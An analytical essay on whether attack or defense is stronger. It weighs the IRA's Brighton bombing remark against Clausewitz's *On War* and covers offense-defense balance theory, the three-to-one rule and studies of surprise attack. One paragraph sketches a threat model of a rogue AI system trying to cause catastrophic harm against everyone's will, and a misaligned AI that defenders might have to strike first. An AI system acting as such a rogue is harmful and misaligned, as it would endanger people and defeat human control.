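# The Attacker's Initiative and the Strength of Defense in Conflict

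## Two opposed claims about attack and defense

Soldiers, political scientists and computer-security specialists have long asked whether it is better to attack or defend in a conflict. Two of the best-known answers contradict each other. The answer favoring attack comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary organization that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and her ministers were staying for their party's conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher survived. Later that day the IRA told the British government: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." *The Iron Lady and the IRA* (McIntyre, 2024) takes this wording from a 2001 book by the journalist Peter Taylor, and An Phoblacht (2016), the republican movement's newspaper,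 prints the same words. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz gave the opposite answer in *On War* (1832), where he held that defense is the intrinsically stronger form of war because it is easier to hold ground than to take it.

Both claims can be right because they concern different quantities. The IRA's claim is about the probability that at least one attack in a long series succeeds. That probability rises with every attempt. An attacker with a one-in-twenty chance of success each time is more likely than not to have succeeded at least once after fourteen independent tries. Clausewitz compared how much force one side needs to keep something with how much the other needs to take it, when both start with equal means. A fortress that takes little force to hold can still fall to the hundredth assault. Neither quantity determines who wins, because the IRA's leaves out what the attacker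 loses in each attempt and gains from a single success, and Clausewitz's leaves out how many places the defender has to hold at once.

### Initiative, vector and attack surface

At Brighton the IRA had the initiative, which is the freedom to decide whether, where, when and how a clash begins, so that the other side must react. Clausewitz defines defense by the lack of initiative, and his only test for telling defense from attack is whether a side awaits the blow.

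Initiative consists of several advantages. One is surprise, when the defender does not know an attack is coming, or misjudges its strength, until it is too late to prepare. The IRA member Patrick Magee hid the Brighton bomb in room 629 twenty-four days before it exploded, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*. Tony Wakeford, a police sergeant who served on the outer cordon in the week before the conference, recalled in a comment on the National Archives' *The Brighton bomb* (2014) that his detachment had no idea a device was already inside.

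The attacker also chooses the vector, meaning the route or method of attack, and the timing. Magee chose the space under a bath five floors above Thatcher's suite, and a night during the conference when much of the British government would be sleeping under one roof.

These advantages can conflict. A long-delay timer let the IRA plant the bomb before the police were watching, but it also fixed the time of the explosion weeks before anyone could know where in her suite Thatcher would be. When the bomb exploded at 2.54 in the morning, she was still up and had just been working on her conference speech. McIntyre judges that it would probably have killed her if she had been in her bathroom, a few metres away.

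A vector is one route of attack, and the attack surface is all the points at which a system could be attacked. The hotel's attack surface included every guest room, staff entrance and delivery, and the road outside. For a company's computers, it includes each server that faces the internet, each laptop, and each employee who might open a forged email. The defender has to worry about the whole surface, while the attacker needs to study only the part it plans to use. Clausewitz similarly acknowledged that an attacking army could strike any point along the defended line in full force, but he thought the defender could surprise the attacker in return through the strength and direction of its counterattacks.

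Current writing on computer security contains the same tension. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that scholars have made for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one. The offensive arguments include the claims that attackers need one success and that they choose whom to strike, when, and to what end. The defensive arguments include the claims that defenders decide the layout of the digital terrain and that attackers must get through every defense they meet. An attacker therefore needs only one route to work, but every step of that route must succeed.

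### Clash, campaign and conflict

Which side is attacking depends on whether one looks at a clash, a campaign or the whole conflict. A clash is a single encounter, such as one battle, one bombing or one break-in. A campaign is a connected series of clashes with a common objective, and the whole conflict runs until one side gives up or the two settle. Clausewitz drew much the same distinction between engagement, campaign and war, and pointed out that an army can fight a defensive campaign with offensive battles by waiting for the enemy to enter its territory and then attacking.

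The IRA's statement gets much of its force from shifting between these levels. Luck in one clash matters only as far as it helps the campaign. The IRA had been lucky before. In 1979 it killed Lord Mountbatten, a cousin of the Queen, a few months after a different republican group had killed Airey Neave, one of Thatcher's closest political allies. McIntyre finds that these deaths hardened Thatcher's stance. The IRA nonetheless expected that killing her too would lead the British to ask whether staying in Northern Ireland was worth it.

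The Brighton bomb did not bring the campaign closer to that goal. The conference reopened at 9.30 the same morning. Six days later, Thatcher wrote in a note reproduced by the National Archives that the bomb "has slowed things down" in her government's talks with Ireland. Republicans later read the Anglo-Irish Agreement of November 1985, which gave the Irish government a consultative role in Northern Ireland, as a concession that the bomb had forced. McIntyre disagrees, arguing that Thatcher was already seeking security cooperation with Dublin in 1983 and that Brighton led her to bargain harder.

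This evidence is limited because McIntyre relied partly on Thatcher's memoirs for the talks, and Thatcher had a strong motive to deny that a bomb had influenced her. The bomb also failed to kill her, so nobody knows what a British government would have done if it had. McIntyre credits earlier IRA attacks in England with pushing Thatcher toward the talks, so a series of bombings may have shifted British policy even though one spectacular bombing did not.

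### The offense-defense balance

Political scientists call the comparison that Clausewitz made the offense-defense balance. Lohn credits Robert Jervis, an American scholar of international relations, with starting the theory in 1978. For Jervis, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true. He asked when states that only want to be safe end up threatening each other, and he argued that a strong defensive advantage lets them arm without frightening their neighbors.

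Jervis split the balance between attack and defense into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. He thought the first question mattered most for arms races, and that the second decided how easily a crisis turns into a war.

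Later writers have applied the idea beyond armies, and in its general form the offense-defense balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it. An essay on the blog The Course Correct writes it as a ratio, with the attacker's cost first. If seizing half of a neighboring country would cost the attacker $3 billion, and the neighbor could defeat the attempt by spending $1 billion, the balance is 3:1. Any ratio above one favors defense, but the favored side can still lose. If costs grow in proportion, a defender must spend $4 billion to stop an attacker who spends $12 billion, so a defender who has only $2 billion loses.

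Extending the example to ten separate sites shows how the two opening claims fit together. If securing each site against a $3 million attack costs $1 million, the ratio of attack cost to defense cost at each site is 3:1, as Clausewitz would expect. But if the attacker can pick any one of the ten and the defender cannot find out which, the defender must spend $10 million to stop a $3 million attack. The ratio for the whole set is then 3:10, in the attacker's favor, even though no single site has become easier to take. The defender avoids the extra cost if one defense covers all ten sites, or if a warning comes early enough to move the guards.

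### Why there is no single balance

Course Correct centers on an objection that the arithmetic already suggests: the balance can be measured only for a given goal, a given set of weapons and terrain, and a given pair of opponents. The invader who faces 3:1 when it wants half of its neighbor's territory might face only 1:1 if it tries to take all of it, because the defender may have to spread a small population across the whole country. Against a more exposed neighbor, the same invader might face 1:2, which favors offense.

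The roles can also reverse. Suppose the first neighbor has built its army mainly for attack, so the balance when it invades is 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives what the essay calls the compound balance, 3:1 × 1:6 = 1:2. The original invader pays three times as much as its opponent when it attacks but six times as much when it defends, so attacking is the less bad option. Its opponent has the advantage in both roles, and a larger one in attack. Both countries therefore have a reason to attack first, even though the 3:1 balance clearly favors defense.

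Strengthening a defense against one enemy can even weaken it against another. In the essay's hypothetical example, a country walls itself off from an invader, and a third country then becomes readier to use a contagious biological weapon because the walls make the disease less likely to spread back to it. A wall that stops armies may do little to stop a disease, but the example shows why labeling a technology defensive doesn't guarantee its effect.

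Weapons change what the balance between attack and defense means, as well as which side it favors. Jervis noted that no defense against nuclear weapons works, yet the result resembles a world where defense dominates, because an attacker expects to be destroyed in return.

Lohn reaches a similar conclusion about computer security by different reasoning. People use "offense-defense balance" to refer to the money each side spends, the damage attacks do, the stability of relations between states, the power to coerce, or inconvenience, including the frustration of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable." Even spending is hard to compare, because published estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts the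 balance, since that doesn't require agreement on where the balance stands now.

### What counts as a win

Which of the two opening claims matters more depends on whether the defender can survive a loss.

In a war between states, the attacker usually wants conquest and the defender wants to preserve what it has. A defender can lose a battle or a province and still win, and Clausewitz thought that every day the attacker failed to use helped the defender. A single lucky attack rarely decides such a war. Clausewitz accepted that strategic surprise had sometimes ended a war at once, but only when the victim had made exceptional mistakes.

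A terrorist campaign works differently, because the bombers cannot take territory and have to persuade a government to give it up. They win if the government concedes and lose if it keeps governing until the bombing stops. According to McIntyre, the British in the early 1980s were willing to live with a level of IRA violence they considered tolerable. The IRA addressed both Thatcher and the British state as "you," but a single successful attack on Thatcher would have killed her, while the state could have survived it.

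No single definition of winning covers every kind of attacker in computer security. Lohn lists states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders. A criminal who extorts money wins when any victim pays, and can pass over the well-guarded ones. A spy who wants the files of one particular agency has to get past that agency's defenses. Defenders seldom aim to prevent every break-in, and instead try to keep the damage and the cost of protection tolerable over years. They can often restore what an attack has broken, but they cannot undo the theft of information. Lohn reports that many scholars consider the effects of cyberattacks so far small and reversible, but adds that this may understate the value of the information that attackers collect.

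The defender's position is worst against a rogue, meaning a single AI system, person or small group trying to cause great harm against the will of everyone else. If a rogue could at most black out one city, everyone else would be free to make repairs and hunt it down. If it could release a pathogen that spreads around the world, one success might be enough, because no later victory would make up for it, and the IRA's claim would fully apply. But the IRA could lose a bomber and try again. A rogue that its opponents would capture or shut down after one detected attempt must also be lucky every time, at least until it is ready to strike. The Course Correct treats lone-wolf bioterrorism as a case where the roles of attacker and defender stay fixed, but says that a confrontation with a misaligned AI system, one that acts on its own toward goals its makers never intended, could push the defenders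 into attacking first.

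## Clausewitz's argument that defense is the stronger form of war

In Book VI of *On War*, Clausewitz begins his case for defense with the two sides' aims. He calls the defender's aim, to keep what it has, negative and the attacker's aim, to take it, positive. He reasons that if both sides have equal means, the negative aim is easier to achieve.

Part of the defender's advantage comes from the attacker's pauses. Whether the attacker stops out of fear, laziness or a mistaken view of the situation, the defender benefits without effort. Clausewitz saw the same advantage in lawsuits, where a Latin proverb calls those in possession blessed. He credited such pauses with saving Prussia from ruin more than once in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), when Frederick the Great was fighting Austria, Russia and France together. The rest of the advantage comes from terrain, which mostly helps the side already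 occupying it.

Clausewitz gets from "easier" to "stronger" by comparing what each side stands to gain. Conquest adds to the conqueror's resources, while a successful defense only preserves what the defender already had. The attacker therefore seeks a larger gain but has to fight in the harder way to get it. Clausewitz concludes that a side should defend only as long as its weakness forces it to, and should attack once it is strong enough. He thought a war naturally begins on the defensive and ends on the offensive, and he considered a defense that never hits back absurd.

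### What favors each side

Clausewitz uses "tactics" for the conduct of a battle and "strategy" for the use of battles to win a war. When he compares attack and defense, he leaves out numbers, courage and discipline, since these help an army in either role. That leaves three things that can decide a battle: terrain, surprise, and attacks from several sides at once. In strategy he adds a prepared theater of war (the region where the war is fought, with its fortresses and supply depots), the support of the people, and moral forces, meaning the emotions that can carry an army along.

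Terrain favors the defender in both tactics and strategy. It slows the attacker, and in *On War* Clausewitz also stresses that it conceals the defender. An attacking army has to approach on roads and paths where it can be watched, while the defender can stay hidden until almost the decisive moment. Even ordinary ground helps the side that knows it.

Clausewitz argues that in battle the attacker gets one complete surprise, when its whole army attacks the defender's whole army. After that, the defender can surprise the attacker repeatedly with counterattacks. He makes the same argument about attacks from several sides. A moving army can surround a stationary one, catching its soldiers in crossfire and making them afraid that their retreat will be cut off. Once the fighting has started, though, defending units are better placed to surround parts of the attacking force.

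Clausewitz conceded more to the attacker in strategy, where a surprise can decide the whole war. He thought this rare because a defender that has kept its army together can march to meet an invader on an unexpected route, at full strength, within a few days. The defender therefore doesn't have to spread its army over every possible route, and the invader gains little by its choice. A few days' delay is too long, however, if the unguarded road leads to an important depot, an unready fortress or the capital, or if the invader can cut off the defender's retreat. Invaders also often have to advance in several columns to feed themselves, which lets the defender attack one column with its whole army.

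Only the side with the initiative can surround its opponent across a whole country, and the defender cannot surround the attacker in return, as it can in a battle. Clausewitz thought the attacker gained little from this at first. Armies several days' march apart cannot fire on the same target, a country has too many ways out to block, and the defender in the middle has shorter distances to cover. The danger to an army's supply line grows as an invasion goes deeper, so it eventually falls mainly on the invader.

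The prepared theater also favors the defender, who stays close to its own fortresses and depots while the invader leaves its own behind. The population usually favors the defender too. Clausewitz observes in *Excerpts from On War* that every patrol and sentry has to ask the inhabitants for news of friend and foe, which gives the defender better information even when nobody takes up arms. He also expected other states to aid a defender more readily than an attacker, because most of them benefit from keeping things as they are.

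In Clausewitz's account, moral forces favor neither side. Panic in the enemy's ranks helps an attacker most, but it usually sets in only after the decisive blow. He granted that soldiers feel superior when they attack, but thought that victory or defeat soon outweighed the feeling.

### Why he doubted large surprises

In Book III, chapter 9, Clausewitz says that surprise lies behind almost every operation, because it is how a side gets more troops to the decisive point than its opponent expects. He doubted, however, that it could often succeed on a large scale. An army could gain a day's march on its enemy and seize a road or a position, but little usually followed from that. To decide a war by surprise, a state had to hide months of preparation, including the filling of depots and long marches whose purpose its neighbors could guess.

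Clausewitz's evidence on surprise comes from a handful of campaigns. In July 1760 Frederick left Dresden to strike at an Austrian corps, then turned back against the city. He gained nothing by either move and lost the fortress of Glatz in the meantime. Napoleon twice turned from Dresden in 1813 to catch the Prussian general Blücher and failed both times. In February 1814 he did catch Blücher's army, strung out over three days' march, and beat it piece by piece. Clausewitz attributed this partly to luck, since Napoleon hadn't known how spread out his opponent was. He also acknowledged surprises with very large results, including Napoleon's crossing of the Alps in 1800 and Frederick's invasion of the Austrian province of Silesia at the start of his reign. Because Clausewitz picked the cases himself, they show that surprise can fail even for the best commanders, but not how often it does.

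### How attacks run down

An invader has to rest and guard the land behind it, so every attack includes stretches of defense. Although Clausewitz considers defense the stronger form of war, he argues in Book VII that an invader's defense is of the worst kind. When the day's fighting stops, the defender rests in a position it has chosen and knows, close to its supplies, while the invader camps wherever it has ended up. Clausewitz compares the invader to a blind man groping his way in.

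The invader also weakens as it advances. It has to leave troops behind to occupy territory, protect its supply line and besiege fortresses. It loses men to battle and sickness, its reinforcements must travel farther, its effort slackens and its allies may drop out. The defender sometimes weakens even faster, but Clausewitz thought this rare.

Some invasions bring peace before their strength runs out. Most reach what Clausewitz calls the culminating point, where the invader has just enough force left to hold what it has taken until a peace settlement. If it goes further, the balance turns against it, and he thought the counterblow was usually more violent than the original attack. An invader can easily go too far because it wants territory and so has a reason to keep advancing while it has the upper hand, and because nobody can measure exactly when it loses that advantage.

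His main example was Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. Using figures from Chambray, a French historian of the campaign, he put the central army that crossed the Niemen River in June at 301,000 men. Fifty-two days and about 350 miles later, it had lost some 95,000 men to sickness and straggling, and perhaps 10,000 in battle. By the time it reached Moscow it had lost 198,000 in total, about two-thirds of the original force, although it had marched in summer and not on the worst roads.

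These numbers reflect the effects of a long march under bad conditions, which are not quite the same as the effects of attacking. Clausewitz also records that the Russian army that pursued the French out of Russia set off with 120,000 men and reached Vilna with 30,000, although it was operating in its own empire and lost few men in combat. Fighting at home was a real advantage, but mostly for the side that could stay in place.

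### Why wars pause

Wars contain long stretches in which nobody fights, and Clausewitz thought this needed explaining. If one commander would gain by putting off the decision for four weeks, his opponent must lose by the delay and should want to fight now. Because their interests are directly opposed, which Clausewitz calls "polarity," one side should always have a reason to act.

His answer, in Book I, chapter 1, is that polarity applies to the outcome of a fight but not to the choice between attacking and defending, because attack and defense differ in strength. If A would rather attack B in four weeks than today, B would rather be attacked today. But B should not necessarily attack today, because B would then give up the advantages of defending.

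Suppose, for example, that defending multiplies an army's strength by 1.5. B has 100 units, while A has 80 now and expects to have 110 next month. If B attacks now, its 100 units face a defense worth 120, and the attack fails. If A attacks next month, its 110 units face a defense worth 150, and that attack also fails. Neither side attacks, even though both know that A is gaining strength relative to B. If defending multiplied strength by only 1.2, A's 80 units would be worth 96 today, and B would have good reason to attack before A's reinforcements arrived.

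Clausewitz believed that the advantage of defense was large enough to explain most pauses in war. But he also thought that commanders know little about their opponents and may wait because they wrongly believe the other side should move. Long pauses are therefore only weak evidence for the strength of defense.

### What the argument proves

Clausewitz advised only the stronger side to attack, so if commanders followed his advice, attackers could win most wars even though defense was the stronger form. A count of victories therefore cannot settle whether he was right unless it also accounts for each side's strength.

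Clausewitz's chapter on numbers, in Book III, implies a limit on the defender's advantage in a single battle. He thought that between the similar armies of Europe, a considerable superiority in numbers, which need not exceed two to one, would normally ensure victory however bad the other circumstances. In modern European history he found only two clear victories over an enemy at least twice as large. Frederick the Great beat about 80,000 Austrians with 30,000 men at Leuthen, and 50,000 allied troops with 25,000 men at Rossbach. Frederick won both battles by attacking, though he was fighting the war to keep what he had.

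The phrase "equal means" is also ambiguous. Read narrowly, the claim is that the same troops accomplish more when they defend. But Clausewitz also counts militias, popular uprisings and foreign allies, which give the defender additional forces, and this advantage depends heavily on politics. Poland was the obvious counterexample. Russia, Austria and Prussia divided it among themselves in the late eighteenth century, and no other state took up arms to save it. Clausewitz replied that Poland had long been too disorganized to defend itself and that nobody could expect other states to provide its whole defense. This is a fair description of when allies help, but it means that the states most in need of help are the least likely to get it.

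Clausewitz also argues that if attack were the stronger form, nobody would ever defend, because attack would be both easier and more rewarding. He adds that it is "practically unknown," in a modern translation of *On War*, for commanders with two theaters to attack with the weaker army and defend with the stronger. He takes this as proof that even generals who would rather attack know that defense is stronger.

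Clausewitz's evidence proves less than he thought. A state that is content with its borders will defend them even if attacking would be easy, and a state caught unprepared defends because the attacker has left it no choice. There is also a simpler explanation for why commanders with two theaters attack with the larger army and defend with the smaller. They send the larger army where they want a victory and ask the smaller one only to hold out. This supports the claim that holding out for a while takes fewer troops than winning, but it doesn't show that the defender has the better chance when the two armies are equal.

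Clausewitz himself discusses a weaker side that attacked, Frederick in 1756. He says that if Frederick saw that war was inevitable, and that he could escape destruction only by moving before his enemies, then he had to begin the war himself. Clausewitz would say that Frederick attacked only to defend himself. That describes Frederick's aims well, but in saying it Clausewitz would concede that a weaker side can sometimes do better by striking first.

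The shortcut establishes at most that attack is not stronger in every situation. Clausewitz's sketch of military history leaves room for the possibility that the advantage moves back and forth. In the wars of the seventeenth century, armies took so long to form up that the side already in place had a great advantage, until better drill removed it. Defenders then moved behind rivers and onto high ground, and attackers learned to march around them. Defenders stretched their lines to prevent this, and attackers massed at a few points and broke through. By his own count, the attack had gained the upper hand three times before defenders learned to keep their troops massed, hidden and ready to move. He thought another swing unlikely, and was confident that terrain would always bring the advantage back to the defender. But a defender can lose its country before it learns how to counter a new form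 of attack, as Prussia nearly did when Napoleon destroyed its armies in 1806.

### Later readers

The reading of Clausewitz that takes his claim most seriously centers on that defeat. *The Clausewitz Problem*, an article by Sumida for American army officers, argues that Clausewitz expected France to threaten Prussia again and wanted to show that a country could survive the loss of its army. On this reading, the superiority of defense is one of the two main ideas of *On War*, and it depends more on politics than on terrain. An attacker is fighting for a gain it could do without, while a defender may be fighting for its existence. Sustaining an invasion also takes more effort than resisting one, so the attacker's government is likely to run into trouble at home sooner. If the defender's army collapses, its people can carry on with guerrilla war, as the Spanish did against Napoleon, until the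 attacker settles for less.

Sumida adds that the strength of defense doesn't make attacks bound to fail, and that the outcome depends more on which side is more determined than on the balance of forces. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because determination is hard to measure except by seeing who gave up. Sumida's statement that victory is highly unlikely against a defender with the will to resist at all costs depends heavily on the phrase "at all costs," and few societies know in advance whether they have that will.

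Other scholars have given the claim less weight. Kiesling (2010), a historian at the US Military Academy, reviewed the book in which Sumida set out his interpretation. She describes how Raymond Aron and Peter Paret, two leading interpreters, treated *On War* as unfinished, and how Paret expected a revision to have stressed war's political nature and the difference between limited and absolute war. Sumida thinks Paret's interest in politics made him miss the military argument. Kiesling finds it unremarkable that Clausewitz thought defense stronger, given how much space he devoted to it, but she asks why so many parts of *On War* concern neither defense nor the training of commanders. An article in Military Strategy Magazine notes that Clausewitz also considered Napoleon's aggressive way of making war superior to the cautious methods of the eighteenth century, which is in tension with his claim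 about defense.

Soldiers before 1914 mostly adopted the aggressive half of Clausewitz's argument. Colonel F. N. Maude, the British officer who introduced the 1909 London printing of *On War*, drew from it the lesson that a nation should organize in peacetime to bring every available man and gun to the decisive field as fast as possible. He approvingly quoted the Prussian general von der Goltz, who held that a statesman who has a ready army, sees war as inevitable and "hesitates to strike first is guilty of a crime against his country." Similarly, the French army's 1913 regulations accepted no law but the offensive in the conduct of operations.

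Maude assumed that the argument for defense no longer applied, rather than refuting it. He believed that Germany, on the brink of war with France and Russia in 1887, could probably have defeated France in under six weeks because its army would have been ready first. In terms of the numbers above, B had a brief lead large enough to outweigh A's advantage in defending. His edition carries notes warning that Clausewitz wrote before long-range weapons, and that railways, steamships and telegraphs had "enormously modified" how practicable surprise was. Yet Maude also thought that ten days' warning to France and Russia would have completely defeated the German plan. The plan therefore depended entirely on large-scale surprise, which Clausewitz had thought rare.

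### When the argument applies

Nearly all of the defender's advantages take time to work. Allies have to decide to help, the population has to organize, and the invader has to march far enough from home to wear itself out. Clausewitz's argument therefore holds only if the defender can survive the first blow. He thought it usually could, because a country cannot bring its fortresses, rivers, people and allies into action all at once, and whatever it has not yet used remains after a lost battle. He acknowledged in Book I that if a war consisted of a single decision, each side would have to put everything into preparing for it, since neither could correct an omission afterward.

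The defender also needs territory it can give up while it waits without losing the war. Russia could let Napoleon have Moscow. Clausewitz admitted that Sweden was the only other European country in a similar position, though he thought the same principle worked to a lesser degree elsewhere. Waiting a few days to march against the invader fails if the invader can reach the capital in that time.

Finally, Clausewitz's argument requires that the defender can repair its losses and that the attacker wants something it must then hold. Clausewitz's attackers want territory, so they need supply lines and garrisons and eventually reach a culminating point. The men who bombed the Grand Hotel did not intend to occupy it, and once the bomb was under the bath, they needed no further effort to keep it there.

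## How much surprise and striking first have been worth in war

Clausewitz chose his own examples, so he could not say how much extra strength an attacker usually needs, or how often surprise lets an attacker succeed without it. In the twentieth century, officers and scholars tried to answer both questions by counting battles and wars.

### The three-to-one rule

The best-known rule is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. In the US Army's version, a defender has a better than even chance of beating a force about three times as strong.

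Sources disagree about where the rule came from. The Dupuy Institute, an American organization that compiles battle statistics, thinks it may have grown out of the American Civil War. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, a study of deception in war, traces it to the trenches of the First World War, where it fitted average results. British and American generals then carried it into the Second World War.

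Some versions of the rule concern casualties, and they contradict each other. The Dupuy Institute quotes a 1958 US Army manual in which each side's losses are inversely proportional to its combat power. It also quotes a 1992 version from the research organization RAND in which both sides lose the same fraction of their troops at 3:1. Suppose 3,000 equally capable soldiers attack 1,000. The attacker loses a third as many soldiers as the defender under the first version and three times as many under the second.

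The rule became controversial in the 1980s, when the political scientist John Mearsheimer used it to argue that the Soviet Union and its allies could not quickly overrun Western Europe. They had more troops than NATO, but he doubted that they could reach 3:1 in enough of the places where they would have to break through. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) describes how the military analyst Joshua Epstein criticized this reasoning in the journal *International Security*, citing battle data collected by Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel.

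Epstein and Mearsheimer had their main exchange in the spring of 1989. Epstein pointed out that many attackers had won with far less than a 3:1 advantage. He also objected that a fixed threshold ignores movement, since a defender can fall back to reduce its losses. Mearsheimer replied that the 3:1 rule described breakthrough battles between forces of similar quality, that it allowed exceptions, and that Dupuy's data were unreliable. Dupuy defended his data that summer, and the editors then closed the debate.

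Part of the disagreement comes from applying the same force ratio to fronts of different sizes. Suppose a defender holds five sectors with two divisions in each. An attacker with fourteen divisions has an overall advantage of only 1.4:1. But if it leaves two divisions opposite each of four sectors, it can send the other six against the fifth, where it has a 3:1 advantage. The attacker can therefore reach 3:1 without having three times as many troops overall, if it concentrates its forces in one sector before the defender can move reserves there. This is why the effects of surprise and numbers are hard to separate.

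Tests on larger sets of battles don't support the Army's version. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) uses 672 engagements from 1904 to 1991 for which both the force ratio and the outcome are known. It finds that attackers do clearly better as their numerical advantage grows, but that nothing special happens at three to one. The Dupuy Institute counts 59 Second World War engagements in which the attacker was outnumbered, and attackers won about 29% of them. If a defender could usually beat three times its own strength, such victories should be very rare.

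These figures probably overstate how well outnumbered attackers would do if they attacked at random, because commanders seldom attack a larger force without a reason. They may know that the enemy is exhausted, badly led or not expecting an attack.

### What surprise adds

Whaley tried to measure the value of surprise directly. He looked for every case between 1914 and 1968 in which large-scale surprise or deception opened a war, campaign or major battle between states, and he found 68 in sixteen wars. He added 47 smaller operations that involved surprise or deception and 53 that involved neither. He defined surprise as the victim's failure to predict the attack, and deception as the attacker's attempt to mislead.

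The table adds up Whaley's results for attacks where he had figures for both sides' strength. An attack counts as a success if it achieved about what its planners wanted, or more.

| Period | Surprise | Attacks | Average force ratio | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | Yes | 25 | 2.5:1 | 68% |
| First World War | No | 22 | 1.8:1 | 23% |
| After the First World War | Yes | 67 | 1.2:1 | 69% |
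| After the First World War | No | 34 | 1.1:1 | 15% |

After the First World War, attackers with and without surprise had almost the same advantage in numbers, but those with surprise succeeded more than four times as often.

After removing the most extreme results, Whaley also found that attackers who achieved surprise inflicted 5.3 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.1 for those who did not. Prisoners account for much of the difference, since surprised armies often surrendered in large numbers. Deception seemed to matter too, since attackers who achieved surprise with its help inflicted 6.3 casualties for each of their own, compared with 2.0 for those who achieved surprise without it.

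These differences are probably larger than the real effect of surprise. Whaley collected the ordinary battles for comparison, and he drew neither group at random. He writes in his introduction to the 2007 reprint that he treated lopsided casualties and unexpectedly good results as clues that surprise or deception had been present. A researcher who looks harder for surprise in one-sided victories will find more surprise attacks among them. Defeated generals also have a motive to say that nobody could have seen the attack coming.

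A random sample avoids some of these problems. In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington randomly selected 40 historical battles and found deception in 30–53% of military operations, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80%. Skeffington measured only how common deception is, so Whaley's finding about its value could still be right. But the gap suggests that a collection of famous cases can be quite misleading.

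### Who wins the wars they start

A surprise attack can win a battle without winning the war, so another way to measure the value of striking first is to count how often the side that started a war won it. *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (1998), by the political scientists Reiter and Stam, examined whether democracies win wars between states more often than other governments, and if so, why. Their 2002 book, *Democracies at War*, reports that democracies won 93% of the wars they started, while other governments won about 60% of theirs. Among states that were attacked, democracies won 63% of the time and other governments between 34% and 40%.

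Whatever the type of government, the side that started a war did better than the side that was attacked. This does not necessarily contradict Clausewitz, who wanted only the stronger side to attack. Reiter and Stam explain the democratic record similarly, arguing that elected leaders start only the wars they are very likely to win because they risk losing office if they lose. Any government that thinks before attacking will choose its wars this way to some extent.

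A small example shows how much this can distort a count of victories. Suppose defense is stronger, so that an attacker wins 30% of wars against an equally strong opponent. A state has 100 opportunities to start a war, 80 against equally strong opponents and 20 against opponents so weak that it would win 80% of the time. If it attacked every time, it would win 24 of the first group and 16 of the second, or 40 in all. A sensible government attacks only the 20 weak opponents and wins 16 of those wars. A historian who counts only the wars that took place finds that attackers won 80% of them, although attacking was a disadvantage in all 100 cases.

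To remove the distortion, researchers have to correct for everything that leaders knew when they chose whether to attack. Reiter and Stam's statistical model controls for military capabilities and terrain, but no model can control for a weakness that only the attacker's spies knew about. William Reed and David Clark used simulated data in *War Initiators and War Winners* to examine a related problem, and found that researchers who study how well states fight but ignore how they choose their fights can reach the wrong conclusions. Results also depend on how wars are classified. When Alexander Downes reanalyzed Reiter and Stam's data in 2009, adding wars that ended in draws and separating states that joined a war later from those that started it, the advantage of democracies was no longer statistically significant.

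### Why warnings fail

Whaley found that the victim had some warning, more or less specific, in every case of surprise he studied. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, started from this finding in his 1980 article *Surprise Despite Warning* and his 1982 book *Surprise Attack*. He argued that governments usually receive signs of an attack, but that their leaders then fail to believe the signs, decide what to do or get their forces ready in time.

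Each of these steps takes time, and leaders have reasons to delay. Mobilizing an army is expensive and may provoke the war they hope to avoid. The signs are ambiguous because an enemy that is only bluffing also moves troops to the border. Attackers also often postpone, which makes correct warnings look false. Whaley found that about 44% of the operations he studied started late. Surprise succeeded in 17 of the 20 cases in which the victim had already had a false alarm, compared with 59% of the others. In at least five of those 17 cases, some of the "false" warnings had given the right date before the attacker changed it.

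The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 shows several of these problems together. Ten days earlier, Washington had sent the fleet's commander a message labeled a war warning, but it named targets in Southeast Asia, where American officials expected Japan to strike. The army commander in Hawaii was more worried about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, an American destroyer sank a small submarine near the harbor entrance more than an hour before the first bombs fell. Radar operators then detected the approaching aircraft, but an officer assumed they were American bombers due from California.

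The Americans therefore knew that war was likely, but they were wrong about where and how it would begin. Whaley notes that the Japanese chose a Sunday because they could count on finding the large American warships in port that day. This is the only case in his study where he could show that an attacker deliberately chose a Sunday.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor that the useful signals were lost among a much larger number of irrelevant ones, which she called noise. Whaley thought relying too heavily on this theory was dangerous, because analysts who treat misleading evidence as random noise will miss the possibility that an enemy planted it. He also doubted that experience gave much protection against deception. The British were among the best deceivers of the Second World War, but Hitler kept them worried about an invasion for more than a year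 after he had called it off.

At Pearl Harbor, Japan killed about 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbor, while losing 64 men and 29 aircraft. But the American aircraft carriers were at sea, and six of the battleships later returned to service. Six months later, Japan tried to surprise the Americans again at Midway, but American codebreakers had learned of the plan and the fleet was waiting. Japan lost four carriers there, all of which had taken part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Clausewitz's doubts about surprise fit the war as a whole fairly well, but they fit the opening attack badly.

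### How armies use their forces

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that the way armies use their forces explains more about who wins than their numbers or weapons do. In his account, since about 1917, modern firepower has destroyed any large body of troops that moves in the open. Successful attackers spread out, use cover, move in small groups and combine infantry with artillery that forces the defenders to take cover. Successful defenders also hide and disperse, and they arrange their forces in depth, with reserves behind the front. Biddle called these methods the modern system.

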